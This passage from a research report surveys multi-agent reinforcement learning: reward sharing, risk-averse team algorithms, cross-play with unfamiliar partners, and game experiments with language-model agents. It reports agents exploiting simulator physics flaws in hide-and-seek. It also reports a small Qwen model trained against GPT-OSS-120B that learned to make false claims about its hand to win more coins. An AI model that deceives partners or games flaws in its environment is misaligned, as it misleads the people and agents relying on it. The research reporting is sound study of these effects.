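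Duque and colleagues also tried the obvious remedy of rewarding every agent with the sum of all rewards. With more than two companies and two investors, standard learners failed to find the best outcome for the group, possibly because each agent could no longer tell how its own actions had affected the total. Advantage Alignment still found that outcome with more agents, and also spread investment more evenly across companies. The comparison is complicated by a difference in network sharing, because they gave each method the arrangement that suited it best. In the main experiment, all Advantage Alignment companies shared one network and all investors shared another, while the standard agents did not share networks.

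Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, varied incentives more systematically. They built 20 simulated business relationships, such as joint ventures and app stores, and trained 16 learning algorithms in each. They compared three reward schemes: an agent's own payoff alone, its own payoff plus a weighted share of its partners' payoffs, and a reward shared by the whole group. In 11 of the 20 environments, switching from the first scheme to the second changed whether independent learning or centralised training did best. In the app-store environment, for example, the best independent learner was 8.1 per cent ahead when agents received only their own payoffs, but 1.7 per cent behind when partners' payoffs also counted. One summary in the paper reverses these two results, but its table, figure and later discussion agree with the order given here.

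The reward scheme also affected whether training worked. In an environment with six agents, three related algorithms broke down numerically in all 78 runs where rewards included other agents' payoffs, compared with 4 of 39 runs with private rewards. A researcher who tried only one scheme might have misjudged these algorithms.

In another experiment, Pant and Yu let two partners in a joint venture choose how much to invest and how much of the shared value to grab. They tested 25 combinations of how much an agent gained by grabbing and how much grabbing shrank the shared value, with 1,500 training runs in total. One algorithm, ISAC, grabbed more when it gained more by doing so, and generally less when grabbing did more damage. When grabbing did the least damage, raising the gain from 0.2 to 0.4 raised ISAC's average level of grabbing from about 0.06 to 0.42, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other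 algorithm, IPPO, stopped grabbing altogether in most combinations. Pant and Yu attribute this to a failure to explore, so an agent's apparent restraint may only mean that it has not learned what it could gain by grabbing.

Four of the environments reproduce the history of real partnerships. The one based on Samsung and Sony's joint production of LCD screens scores 98.3 per cent on Pant and Yu's measure of fit. Pant and Yu describe these four cases as existence proofs, not predictions or a representative sample. Simulations of this kind can show what causes what within the world the designer built, but not how many real partnerships, fisheries or markets resemble that world.

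### When agents exploit flaws in the simulator

Agents may also discover that the simulation's rules differ from those its designers intended. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received a reward when all of them were out of sight, and the seekers received the opposite reward. The agents received no reward for using the objects, but over hundreds of millions of games, each team learned to use them in response to the other. Hiders used boxes to barricade themselves in, seekers used ramps to climb over the walls, and hiders then locked the ramps before the seekers could reach them.

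The seekers then surprised the researchers by climbing onto boxes and "surfing" them to the hiders' shelters. This worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was standing on a box. The hiders responded by locking every box before they hid. In other versions, hiders exploited flaws in the simulated physics to push ramps out of the playing area, and seekers used ramps to launch themselves into the air.

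The simulator's rules allowed seekers to win by box surfing, and competition gave them a strong incentive to discover it. A test in such a simulator could overstate an agent's skill if that skill depends on a flaw that the real world lacks. It could also understate the risk from agents that look for flaws in the systems where people deploy them.

### Three kinds of randomness

Randomness can enter a simulation through the rewards, the agents' actions or the way the state changes, and each has a different effect.

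Adding zero-mean noise to the rewards does not change which policy has the highest average return, but it makes that policy harder to find. Suppose two actions differ by 1 point on average and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. An agent has to try each action about 200 times before the difference reaches two standard errors. If other agents change their policies in the meantime, the early trials may no longer be relevant. The theory of fluctuations describes how such noise can also move learners from one equilibrium to another.

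Random changes of state can do lasting damage. Under the regrowth rule of Perolat and colleagues, a patch with two apples left and six empty spots close to both would take about 17 steps on average to grow another apple. If the agents happen to take the last two apples before then, the patch stays empty for the rest of the episode, so bad luck does much more harm when the stock is low.

Randomly replacing actions makes other agents less predictable. If a partner in the stag hunt always intends to hunt stag, but the simulator replaces 40 per cent of its actions with random ones, the partner hunts stag 80 per cent of the time. Hunting stag with this partner is still the better choice. If the simulator replaces more than 60 per cent, the partner hunts stag less than 70 per cent of the time, and hunting hare becomes better.

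### Opponents that change between battles

Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026) studied both changing opponents and replaced actions in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained teams against scripted opponents in a simplified version of the StarCraft battle tasks. The 63 scripts differed in how the opponents moved, whom they attacked and whether they fired at all. Pairing each script with three starting distances gave 189 combinations. In the medium-sized experiment, each team trained on ten combinations and then faced five new ones. The win rates below are averages over five battle scenarios with eight training runs each.

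| Training method | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, a standard method for teams | 53.7% | 19.7% |
| MAPPO that also infers the current situation from past observations | 56.4% | 27.0% |
| A version of MAPPO trained against worst-case changes to actions | 31.7% | 1.8% |
| LEICA, the method that Kim and colleagues propose | 76.1% | 55.1% |

Preparing for the worst case made the team perform worse even against new opponents, where it might have been expected to help. This was probably because the scripted opponents' behaviour differed from the worst-case changes the team had prepared for. Guarding against the wrong uncertainty can lower an agent's return without making it safer.

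The team benefited only a little from inferring which opponent it faced. LEICA also adds a bonus for actions that change parts of the state the opponents are likely to respond to, such as the positions of the team's own units. During training, the bonus shifts towards changes that also help the team win. In a version where the researchers specified which parts of the state the team controls directly, removing the bonus cut the win rate against new combinations from 56.5 to 28.1 per cent. Modelling the opponents was therefore much more useful when the team also learned how to influence them. These opponents react but do not learn, so LEICA influences only their next moves, whereas opponent-shaping methods aim to change opponents' future policies.

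Kim and colleagues then replaced a share of the actions on one side with random ones. The table gives win rates on familiar combinations.

| Share of actions replaced | Opponents' actions: MAPPO | Opponents' actions: LEICA | Own team's actions: MAPPO | Own team's actions: LEICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 76.1% | 53.7% | 76.1% |
| 10% | 27.8% | 71.3% | 52.2% | 60.4% |
| 20% | 64.0% | 83.7% | 39.6% | 50.0% |
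| 40% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 29.4% | 30.1% |

Heavy noise in the opponents' actions made them easy to beat. The same noise in the team's own actions ruined its coordination, and neither method won any battles against new combinations when 40 per cent of those actions were random. But a small amount of noise in the opponents' actions roughly halved the win rate of standard MAPPO. MAPPO may have learned responses that worked only if the opponents followed their scripts exactly, since weaker opponents can't explain the drop. A test with only heavy noise would have missed this weakness and made the two methods look equally robust.

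## Simulations of risk-averse agents and unfamiliar partners

In the StarCraft experiments above, teams faced new opponents, but every agent kept the teammates it had trained with. A deployed agent may have to work with an unfamiliar partner, such as a robot from another manufacturer, a different language model or a person. Agents that do well together in training often fail with such partners, and they can fail in two different ways.

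### Private conventions and free-riding

Suppose two agents each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1 every time, but which one they settle on is down to chance. Two agents from different pairs therefore match one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. If both pulled the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, they would score 0.9.

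The card game Hanabi creates the same problem on a larger scale. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or rank. A team can agree during training that a hint about red means "play your newest card", but a player from another team may take the same hint to mean "discard".

The other kind of failure is free-riding. A pair may score well when one agent does all the work, but two agents that each learned to rely on a partner get nothing done if they are paired.

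### How to read a cross-play matrix

A cross-play test pairs agents from separate training runs, without further learning, and records each pair's score in a matrix. The matrix below uses the contribution game from the discussion of risk aversion, in which both agents receive 1 if at least one contributes, and each contributor loses 0.4. In runs 1 and 3 the first agent learned to contribute, and in runs 2 and 4 the second agent did. Each entry is the average of the two agents' payoffs.

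| First agent from | Second agent from run 1 (rides) | Run 2 (works) | Run 3 (rides) | Run 4 (works) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 (works) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Run 2 (rides) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Run 3 (works) | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Run 4 (rides) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The pairs that trained together, shown on the diagonal, all score 0.8. The other entries average 0.47 and form a checkerboard, the pattern that free-riding produces. Private conventions would instead produce high scores on the diagonal and low scores almost everywhere else.

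High scores throughout a matrix are less conclusive than they seem, because the runs may all have learned the same convention. If so, partners trained by a different method are a harder test.

### Earlier remedies

Researchers took up the problem after finding that agents with near-perfect Hanabi scores in self-play did very badly with independently trained partners. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed other-play, which randomly relabels the equivalent parts of a game during training. If an agent's partner sees the nine equal levers in shuffled order, pulling any of them earns 0.11 on average, so the agent learns to pull the tenth. In Hanabi, the method shuffles the colours, so a signal can't depend on a particular colour. The designer has to know which parts of the game are interchangeable, and many tasks have no such symmetry.

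Another approach is to train agents with a model of human play. Micah Carroll and colleagues found in 2019 that this helped in the cooking game Overcooked, where agents trained by self-play worked well together but much less well with people. The quality of such a model is limited by the recordings used to build it. Other researchers train an agent with a varied population of artificial partners. Qu and colleagues point out that producing a good population usually takes design choices specific to the task, and that the process requires too many resources to be practical for large language models.

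A simpler remedy is to reward agents for acting more randomly during training. This makes elaborate signals unreliable, and in Hanabi it can be enough to make agents from separate training runs compatible. It did not work in the versions of Overcooked and Tag that Qu and colleagues tried.

### Acting on the bad tail of a team's returns

Risk-averse team algorithms offer another way to handle unreliable partners. An ordinary Q-learner stores one number for each action, the average return. A distributional learner stores several, each estimating a quantile, the value below which a given share of returns falls. To learn the 10 per cent quantile, it raises its estimate by 0.1 of a step after every return above the estimate and lowers it by 0.9 of a step after every return below. These adjustments balance when 10 per cent of returns fall below the estimate.

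The agent can then average only the lowest quantiles for each action and choose the action with the best average. This average estimates the conditional value at risk.

Quantiles can miss rare disasters. In the lottery from the start of the report, 90 tickets pay 3, nine pay 0 and one costs 70. Ten evenly spaced quantiles, at 5 per cent, 15 per cent and so on, are one 0 and nine 3s. The worst tenth therefore appears to average 0, but its true average is −7.

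A team faces a further difficulty because its members act separately. Each agent's own best choice has to be part of the team's best choice, and a rule that guarantees this for averages may not do so for tails. Three algorithms handle this differently:

- **RMIX** has each agent act on the conditional value at risk of its own return distribution, and adjusts at every step how much of the tail counts.
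- **RiskQ** builds each quantile of the team's return as a weighted mixture of the same quantile of its members' distributions. This keeps the members' cautious choices consistent with the team's cautious choice for a range of risk measures.
- **DRIMA** separates the risk that comes from teammates from the risk that comes from the environment, and gives each its own setting. According to *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, it does this by feeding different risk levels into the individual agents' values and the team's central value.

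The merging car from the start of the report shows what DRIMA's separation makes possible. The table gives the value of pulling out when the other car makes room 90 per cent of the time. "Pessimistic" means counting only the worst tenth of the possibilities from a given source, and "optimistic" means counting only the best tenth.

| Attitude to the other driver | Pessimistic about the road | Neutral about the road |
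|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | −5 | −3.5 |
| Neutral | −0.5 | 3.7 |
| Optimistic | 0 | 4.5 |

Changing the driver setting moves the value by up to 8 points, and changing the road setting moves it by up to 4.5. An algorithm with a single setting can't combine trust in the driver with caution about the road. DRIMA's designers intended that sort of combination because a teammate, unlike the environment, can adapt to help the agent.

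Optimism of this kind is mainly useful during training. Liu, Guo and Fang (2022), in *Learning Generalizable Risk-Sensitive Policies to Coordinate in Decentralized Multi-Agent General-Sum Games*, gave agents a bonus for actions with a promising upper tail of possible returns and shrank it as training went on. In their stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag alone loses 10, and stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 92 per cent likely to hunt it too. The agents still learned to hunt stag together. They also learned to predict their partner's actions and kept updating that part of their network after training, which helped them avoid exploitation by partners that didn't cooperate.

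RMIX, RiskQ and DRIMA learn return distributions from games among the agents in training. If no teammate ever stood idle in those games, the distributions don't reflect what happens when one does. Being cautious about the worst returns in these distributions is therefore weak protection against an unfamiliar partner.

### Two cars on a two-way road

Slumbers and colleagues tested their variance penalty in the driving simulator highway-env, on a version of the road with the slow tractors. Two learning cars approach from opposite directions, each behind three slower vehicles that never change speed or lane. A car receives a reward of 2 for arriving, −2 for crashing, 0.2 for travelling at a good speed and −0.1 for coming very close to another vehicle.

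Populations of drivers were trained with policy-space response oracles, a method that repeatedly adds a policy that beats a mixture of the old ones. Of the five baselines, one used only the latest policy, one weighted all the old policies equally, one weighted them by a Nash equilibrium, and two weighted them by equilibria that allow for mistakes. The table gives averages over five training runs, with 50 test episodes.

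| Drivers | Crashes | Arrivals | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse equilibrium | 5.5 | 46.0 | 4.36 |
| Latest policy only (fewest crashes among the baselines) | 38.5 | 11.5 | 0.97 |
| Nash equilibrium | 39.5 | 10.5 | 0.85 |
| Quantal response equilibrium (highest reward among the baselines) | 43.0 | 7.0 | 1.60 |

The risk-averse drivers crashed a seventh as often as the best baseline. They waited behind the slow vehicles until the oncoming lane was clear and then overtook, while the Nash drivers pulled out at once and usually crashed. (Crashes and arrivals add up to 50 for each baseline but 51.5 for the risk-averse drivers, so one of those two figures must be slightly off.)

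Caution did not reduce reward here. Slumbers and colleagues don't report speeds or journey times, so any delay from waiting is unknown. But the baselines were trained to maximise average reward and earned less of it than the cautious agents, which suggests that their training got stuck on a poor strategy, not that they accepted crashes in order to go faster.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from attention to the other driver. To train each new policy, Slumbers and colleagues replaced the reward $r$ at every step with

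$$r - \lambda r^2 + 2\lambda r\bar r$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward per step and $\lambda$ was 0.5. If $\bar r$ is 0.1, a crash now costs 4.2 instead of 2, and an arrival brings 0.2 instead of 2. Any driver trained on those numbers would be more careful, whether or not it thought about the car coming the other way. A single-agent method with the same penalty would have been a useful comparison, but the baselines included none.

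Both cars also came from the same population, so the driving test did not involve unfamiliar partners. Slumbers and colleagues tested these separately by putting risk-averse agents together with Nash agents in a stag hunt on a grid. The Nash agents kept going after the stag alone and got hurt, while the risk-averse agents safely gathered plants. When each type played only with its own kind, however, the risk-averse agents earned less than a quarter of what the Nash agents did.

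### Training against a worse version of the partner

Qu and colleagues designed an algorithm specifically for unfamiliar partners, Strategically Risk-Averse Policy Optimization (SRPO). It gives every agent an adversary that stands in for the partner. In each round of training:

1. The agent plays with its adversary instead of its real partner.
2. The agent updates its policy with PPO to raise its return in those games.
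3. The adversary updates its policy to lower the agent's return, but pays a penalty for departing from the real partner's current policy.

The real partners therefore influence each other only through the penalty, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by the risk parameter $\tau$. Suppose the real partner idles 5 per cent of the time. An adversary that idles half the time has a divergence of 0.83, and one that always idles has a divergence of 3.0. If the real partner idles only one time in 1,000, an adversary that always idles has a divergence of 6.9. The adversary therefore incurs a much smaller penalty for exaggerating the partner's existing faults than for inventing new ones.

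This discourages free-riding, because an agent that does no work loses everything when its stand-in partner works less. It also depends on the partner behaving somewhat randomly, since an adversary tied to a partner that never varies has no variation to exaggerate.

The baseline throughout was IPPO, in which each agent runs PPO independently and treats the others as part of the environment. Both methods had the same number of interactions with the environment and took about the same time to train.

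### Results in Overcooked, Tag and Hanabi

For their first test, Qu and colleagues built a small variant of Overcooked in which two agents carry onions to a pot on a five-by-five grid. Both agents receive 1 point when either picks up an onion and 10 when either delivers one, but each loses 0.2 points for every move it makes and 2 for a collision. If one agent picks up and delivers an onion in ten moves while the other stays idle, the first nets 9 points and the second 11.

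With IPPO, one agent always ended up free-riding in this game. It avoided moving and collected the reward from its partner's work, and the cross-play matrix for 30 training runs showed the checkerboard pattern. With $\tau = 10$, agents trained by SRPO shared the work. They scored higher than IPPO agents even with the partners they had trained with, and did equally well with new ones. Free-riding disappeared once $\tau$ passed a threshold, and SRPO kept its advantage over IPPO for values of $\tau$ spanning several orders of magnitude above that threshold.

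Qu and colleagues added a penalty for moving, which ordinary Overcooked doesn't have, to create a temptation covered by their theory, so "always" applies to their variant. The gain in training performance makes sense in this variant because a second worker can deliver more onions. In the contribution game, where one worker is enough, the same risk aversion lowered the average payoff.

In Tag, two chasers share a point whenever one of them catches a runner. IPPO agents did slightly better than SRPO agents in training, but their scores dropped sharply with a new partner or a new runner, while SRPO agents' scores barely changed. SRPO agents also coped better with IPPO-trained partners that had learned to free-ride. The chasers aren't penalised for moving, so an idle one gains nothing by staying still. It may never have learned to help, because its partner was already earning the reward for both.

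The Hanabi test used a reduced game with three colours and three ranks, in two-player and four-player versions. To keep training manageable with four players, one policy controlled all the agents and a single adversary replaced a randomly chosen player. Both methods lost points with unfamiliar partners, but SRPO lost fewer than IPPO. This partial improvement is consistent with how the game works, because an adversary that stays close to the real partner follows nearly the same signalling convention, so training against it does little to prepare an agent for a different convention.

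### Debate between language models

Qu and colleagues also trained pairs of small Qwen language models to solve school maths problems together. Each model first answered alone, then revised its answer twice, each time after reading both models' previous answers. The researchers then paired models of different sizes that had not trained together, and counted a problem as solved only if both gave the right final answer.

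| Pair, by billions of parameters | Both correct with IPPO | Both correct with SRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 60.5% | 62.2% |
| 0.5 and 3 | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.5 and 4 | 84.6% | 87.3% |
| 0.6 and 3 | 57.3% | 61.6% |
| 0.6 and 4 | 71.1% | 84.8% |
| 3 and 4 | 70.9% | 73.2% |

Every pair scored higher with SRPO than with IPPO, by 1.7 to 13.7 percentage points, a relative gain of 2.8 to 19.3 per cent. Qu and colleagues give no margins of error. If they used the standard test set of 1,319 problems, chance could easily explain a gain of 1.7 points but could not explain one of 13.7. The models' accuracy before the debate was about the same under both methods, so SRPO changed how they dealt with each other's answers rather than how well they reasoned alone.

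The smallest model depended heavily on its partner. It must have answered at least 87.3 per cent of problems correctly alongside the largest model, since both had to be right. Alongside an untrained Llama model with a billion parameters, it answered 40.5 per cent correctly, compared with 37.8 per cent under IPPO. It had evidently learned to adopt a better answer when it saw one, and risk-averse training helped little when its partner had none. The other three models gained between 1.6 and 8.4 points over IPPO in the same test.

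### Adversaries that have to be rational

Training against an adversary can reveal an agent's weaknesses, as it did in Go. In a cooperative game, however, the adversary can do the most damage by refusing to cooperate. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) calls this self-sabotage and illustrates it with a game like the following, in which both agents receive the number shown.

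| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary choosing the column always picks E. The row agent then loses 1 whatever it does, so it learns nothing. Lauffer and colleagues therefore allow the adversary only policies that are a best response to some possible partner. This rule excludes E but permits D, which is the best response to a partner that plays B. The row agent now learns to mix A and B evenly, which earns it 0.5 with any rational partner.

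Checking this condition directly would be impractical, so Rational Policy Gradient enforces it through training. The adversary only maximises its own reward, in games with a third agent, the manipulator, which uses opponent shaping to steer what the adversary learns. Like LOLA, the manipulator looks ahead through the adversary's learning step, and it steers the adversary towards a policy that works well with the manipulator but badly with the agent under test. The adversary also plays a few training games with the agent under test, so that it doesn't fail merely because that agent is unfamiliar.

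In a small Overcooked kitchen, the method found a weakness in a self-play agent that scored 240 with its usual partner. The agent relied on both cooks circling the kitchen clockwise. The pair scored 4.6 when its partner was an adversary that went anticlockwise, which is also a sensible way to play.

Lauffer and colleagues also used the method to train pairs of agents to score highly with themselves and poorly with each other, so that their differences would expose weaknesses. Without the rationality condition, these agents stood in front of the plate dispenser and blocked any partner they didn't recognise. They scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other. With the condition, they scored 240 both with themselves and with each other, because this kitchen gives agents little reason to adopt genuinely different strategies. In a kitchen where one cook passes onions to the other, agents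 trained with the condition could receive onions from nearly any partner. Self-play agents from two groups that differed only in how randomly they had trained could not work together at all.

The robustness did not carry over to every game. In a coin-collecting task where agents could not see each other, a self-play agent and an agent from this diversity training both scored 0.96 under one rational attack, close to their usual 0.98. A second attack, which searched for partners that another agent could work with but the victim could not, exposed a weakness the first had missed and cut their scores to 0.16 and 0.25. Agents trained against this second kind of adversary scored 0.84.

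SRPO and Rational Policy Gradient restrict the adversary in different ways, and each allows behaviour that the other blocks. Suppose a partner in the small game above plays C 98 per cent of the time and D and E 1 per cent each. SRPO penalises drifting towards D and towards E equally, so its adversary prefers sabotage. Rational Policy Gradient rules out sabotage but permits a convention the partner has never used. It also permits free-riding wherever effort is penalised, because doing nothing is then a best response to a partner that does everything.

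Qu and colleagues compared SRPO only with IPPO, so their experiments don't show which restriction better prepares an agent for unfamiliar partners. Rational Policy Gradient takes more computation than SRPO. Its diversity training took about three times as long as the version without manipulators, which was already about twice as slow as the other training. The method also needs large batches because its gradients are noisy. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that training converges to rational policies.

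### When the environment changes instead of the partner

A team can also break down because the world differs from the simulator. In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) prepare teams for a range of environments around the training environment. They show that each agent can't simply prepare for its own worst case. In a building, for example, the controller of a sunny office might prepare for a heatwave and the controller of a shaded one for a cold spell, although the building will never face both at once. Their method has all the agents prepare for the single environment that is worst for the team.

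One version assumes that, with probability $\rho$, any step may lead to a failure state worth nothing. The learning target then becomes

$$r + \gamma(1-\rho)\,\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the best next action}]$$

which is what an ordinary learner would use with a lower discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the team behaves as if its discount factor were 0.89. Such a team is cautious only in the sense that it counts less on the future. The other version lets an adversary shift a share $\rho$ of the probability from good next states to bad ones, which targets the environment's dangers more directly.

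Qu, Yeh and colleagues trained teams of agents to control heating and cooling in one simulated climate and season, then tested them in others. When both the climate and the season changed, their methods improved on three standard team algorithms by about 4 to 43 per cent according to their table, a wider range than the 10 to 40 per cent they state. The largest gain was over the simplest of the three algorithms, where an existing robust method did about as well (0.624 against 0.627). Some of the smaller gains are within the variation between training runs.

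In a StarCraft battle with noise added to the enemies' observed positions, a small $\rho$ raised the win rate and a large one lowered it. This kind of training guards against environment risk but doesn't reduce strategic risk, because every agent is still adapted to the teammates it trained with.

### Setting the level of caution

With all these methods, someone has to decide how cautious the agent should be. Qu and colleagues used $\tau = 10$ in Overcooked, Tag and the debates but 0.01 in Hanabi, so the adversary's penalty for straying weighed 1,000 times as much in Hanabi. Slumbers and colleagues set their variance penalty at 0.5 for driving and 0.15 for the stag hunt. A setting that works in one game is a poor guide to what will work in another. Qu, Yeh and colleagues chose $\rho$ more systematically, by training in one climate and comparing settings in two others. A designer could do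 the same with partners, provided that those held out for the comparison resemble the ones the agent will meet.

That condition is demanding when the partners are people. The unfamiliar partners in these experiments were mostly agents trained in the same small game with the same rewards, often by the same algorithm from a different random start. All the experiments with risk-averse training described here used simulated partners, and Qu and colleagues leave collaboration with people to future work.

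People would also respond to the agent. In the contribution game, a self-interested partner does better to stop contributing once it can expect the other agent to contribute more than 60 per cent of the time. An agent that has learned to cover for an unreliable partner could therefore lead a reliable one to stop contributing. Cross-play can't reveal this agent-induced feedback because it freezes both policies.

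## Experiments with language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far began with random policies and could influence one another only through their moves in a game. A language model has already been trained on text that includes accounts of the prisoner's dilemma, price cartels and broken promises. It can also adapt to a partner within a conversation without any change to its weights, and it can make offers, threats and false claims.

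A language-model agent's behaviour can be hard to explain, because a model that cooperates may have predicted that its partner would cooperate, imitated an example, or followed a hint in the prompt. Researchers who train models in games at least control what the training rewards, but those who test finished models can separate these explanations only by changing what the model sees.

### Steering another model's learning

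*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model can shape what another learns. Both players were copies of Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Each move was a single token such as C or D, so the models could not talk or reason in writing.

The opponent was a naive learner that updated its weights with PPO after every 20-round match. The shaper updated only after a series of five matches, to raise its total score across all five. Its input included the previous round and a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. Like M-FOS, it could learn moves that increased its score only once the opponent had changed. The table gives average points per round after training.

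| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with a bonus to the shaper for mutual cooperation | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The results imply payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. If the opponent had earned at least the 1 point that constant defection guarantees, the shaper could have earned at most 3.67. The shaper earned 3.96, so it went beyond the extortion Press and Dyson described, as DUOS did with its naive opponents.

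In the stag hunt, nine out of ten pairs of naive learners settled on hare, while every pair with a shaper settled on stag. The shaper did not have to value its partner's payoff, because hunting stag together was also best for the shaper. In the prisoner's dilemma, Segura and colleagues got mutual cooperation only by making it the outcome with the highest payoff for the shaper. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs did not produce mutual cooperation, because in the resulting equilibrium the shaper cooperated and the opponent defected.

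Extra information alone did not produce exploitation. An ordinary learner that received a summary of the current match did not shape its opponent. This control is imperfect because the shaper's summary covered all five matches.

The design also makes it unclear how much the shaper influenced its opponent and how much it only learned to predict it. In matching pennies, an opponent that loses nearly every round must be almost perfectly predictable. The shaper may have taught it a predictable habit or discovered one it already had. Segura and colleagues trained a new shaper for each opponent and tested it on the same opponent, so the scores don't show whether a shaper could influence a model it hadn't trained against.

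### What ordinary training does to cooperation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used larger models in three games and let them talk in one. The first game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves renamed A and B so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. In the second, agents divided hats, books and balls whose values to each agent were public.

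The third game, Trust-and-Split, gives each agent a private rock-paper-scissors hand. Each coin is worth 10 points to the agent with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both say at the same time how many of the ten coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, the game divides the coins in proportion to their requests.

If both agents ask for all ten coins, each gets five. One agent then earns 50 points and the other 5, for an average of 27.5. If the agent with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other earns 100 and the average rises to 50. An agent that asks for nothing loses 5 points and its partner gains 50, so both gain over many rounds if they take turns.

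Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent maximised its own reward against a copy of itself, led to greedy play in all three games and in every model family tested. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models started out fairly cooperative but lost this tendency during training. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

Piche and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model using Advantage Alignment, the shaping method described earlier. They compared it with a model trained to maximise the sum of both agents' rewards. The table gives the average points per round in Trust-and-Split.

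| First agent trained on | Second agent trained on | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | Own reward | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | Summed rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Summed rewards | Own reward | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Own reward | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Summed rewards | 44.9 | 37.1 |

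The model trained on summed rewards did best with a copy of itself and worst with a greedy partner. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gain from cooperation for protection against greedy partners, and they also took more than an equal share from the generous model. An untrained model told to play something like tit-for-tat did so in the prisoner's dilemma, but cooperated less robustly in the other two games.

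Without the shaping term, the agents became greedy in every run, even though they still played against earlier versions of themselves. Those versions probably varied less than the random strategies that led Weis and colleagues' agents to cooperate.

Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play. If those two scored 27.5 in Trust-and-Split, the other six averaged about 46. With a different model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. The method uses both agents' rewards during training, which a developer would not normally have for a competitor's model.

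Piche and colleagues also trained the small Qwen model against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, said that it therefore valued the coins more, and asked the large model to take fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted these false claims.

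This doesn't show that the small model understood what its partner believed, because training reinforces any message that raises the score. As in the Go experiments, an attacker trained against one fixed target found a weakness that the target had despite its general ability. A new learner trained in the same way against a fixed Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, because that agent punished greed.

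*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained models in games where players have hidden roles and try to sway one another's votes. Rewarding only wins and losses did not reliably teach the models to read and influence other players, since it is hard to tell from the final result which statement or vote helped. Adding rewards for both skills improved play, much as LEICA's bonus for influence did in the StarCraft battles.

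*SPIRAL* (2025) uses self-play on zero-sum games to train general reasoning. Players in these games gain nothing by cooperating, so success in them would be poor evidence of how a model treats a partner whose interests it partly shares.

### How finished models choose in one-off games

In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without training them further. They turned entries from a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the incentives of a simple two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. Each model played both sides, and an outcome counted as a success if it gave the two players the highest possible combined payoff.

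| Game | Scenarios | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2–98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36–92% |
| Stag hunt | 317 | 57% | 20–85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50–92% |
| Battle of the sexes | 141 | 47% | 23–68% |
| No conflict | 28 | 100% | 96–100% |

In the battle of the sexes, both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. The success rate across all the scenarios was 61 per cent, and it was 6 percentage points lower on average when different models played each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always cooperated and Grok 4.1 Fast almost never did, so an average over models is a poor guide to how any one of them behaves.

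GPT-5.1 wrote and checked the stories, and two people classified a sample of 30. They agreed with each other on 26, which suggests that the stories convey their intended games fairly clearly. Their agreement doesn't show that real decisions about weapons or medicine have those incentives.

The wording of a scenario affected the models' choices even when the incentives stayed the same. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories lowered the success rate in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken by 10.6 percentage points on average. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and gave only the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, models chose the equilibrium, mutual defection, 91 per cent of the time. In coordination games, shuffling the order of the options cut success by 10.5 percentage points, so some of the apparent coordination came from models picking whichever option was listed first.

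Better predictions can't explain cooperation in a single-round prisoner's dilemma, unless a model assumes its partner will make the same choice it does. The effect of the stories suggests instead that the wording brings up norms or associations. In the models' written reasoning, concern for total welfare was more common before good outcomes and payoff maximisation before bad ones, though this reasoning may not reveal what caused a choice.

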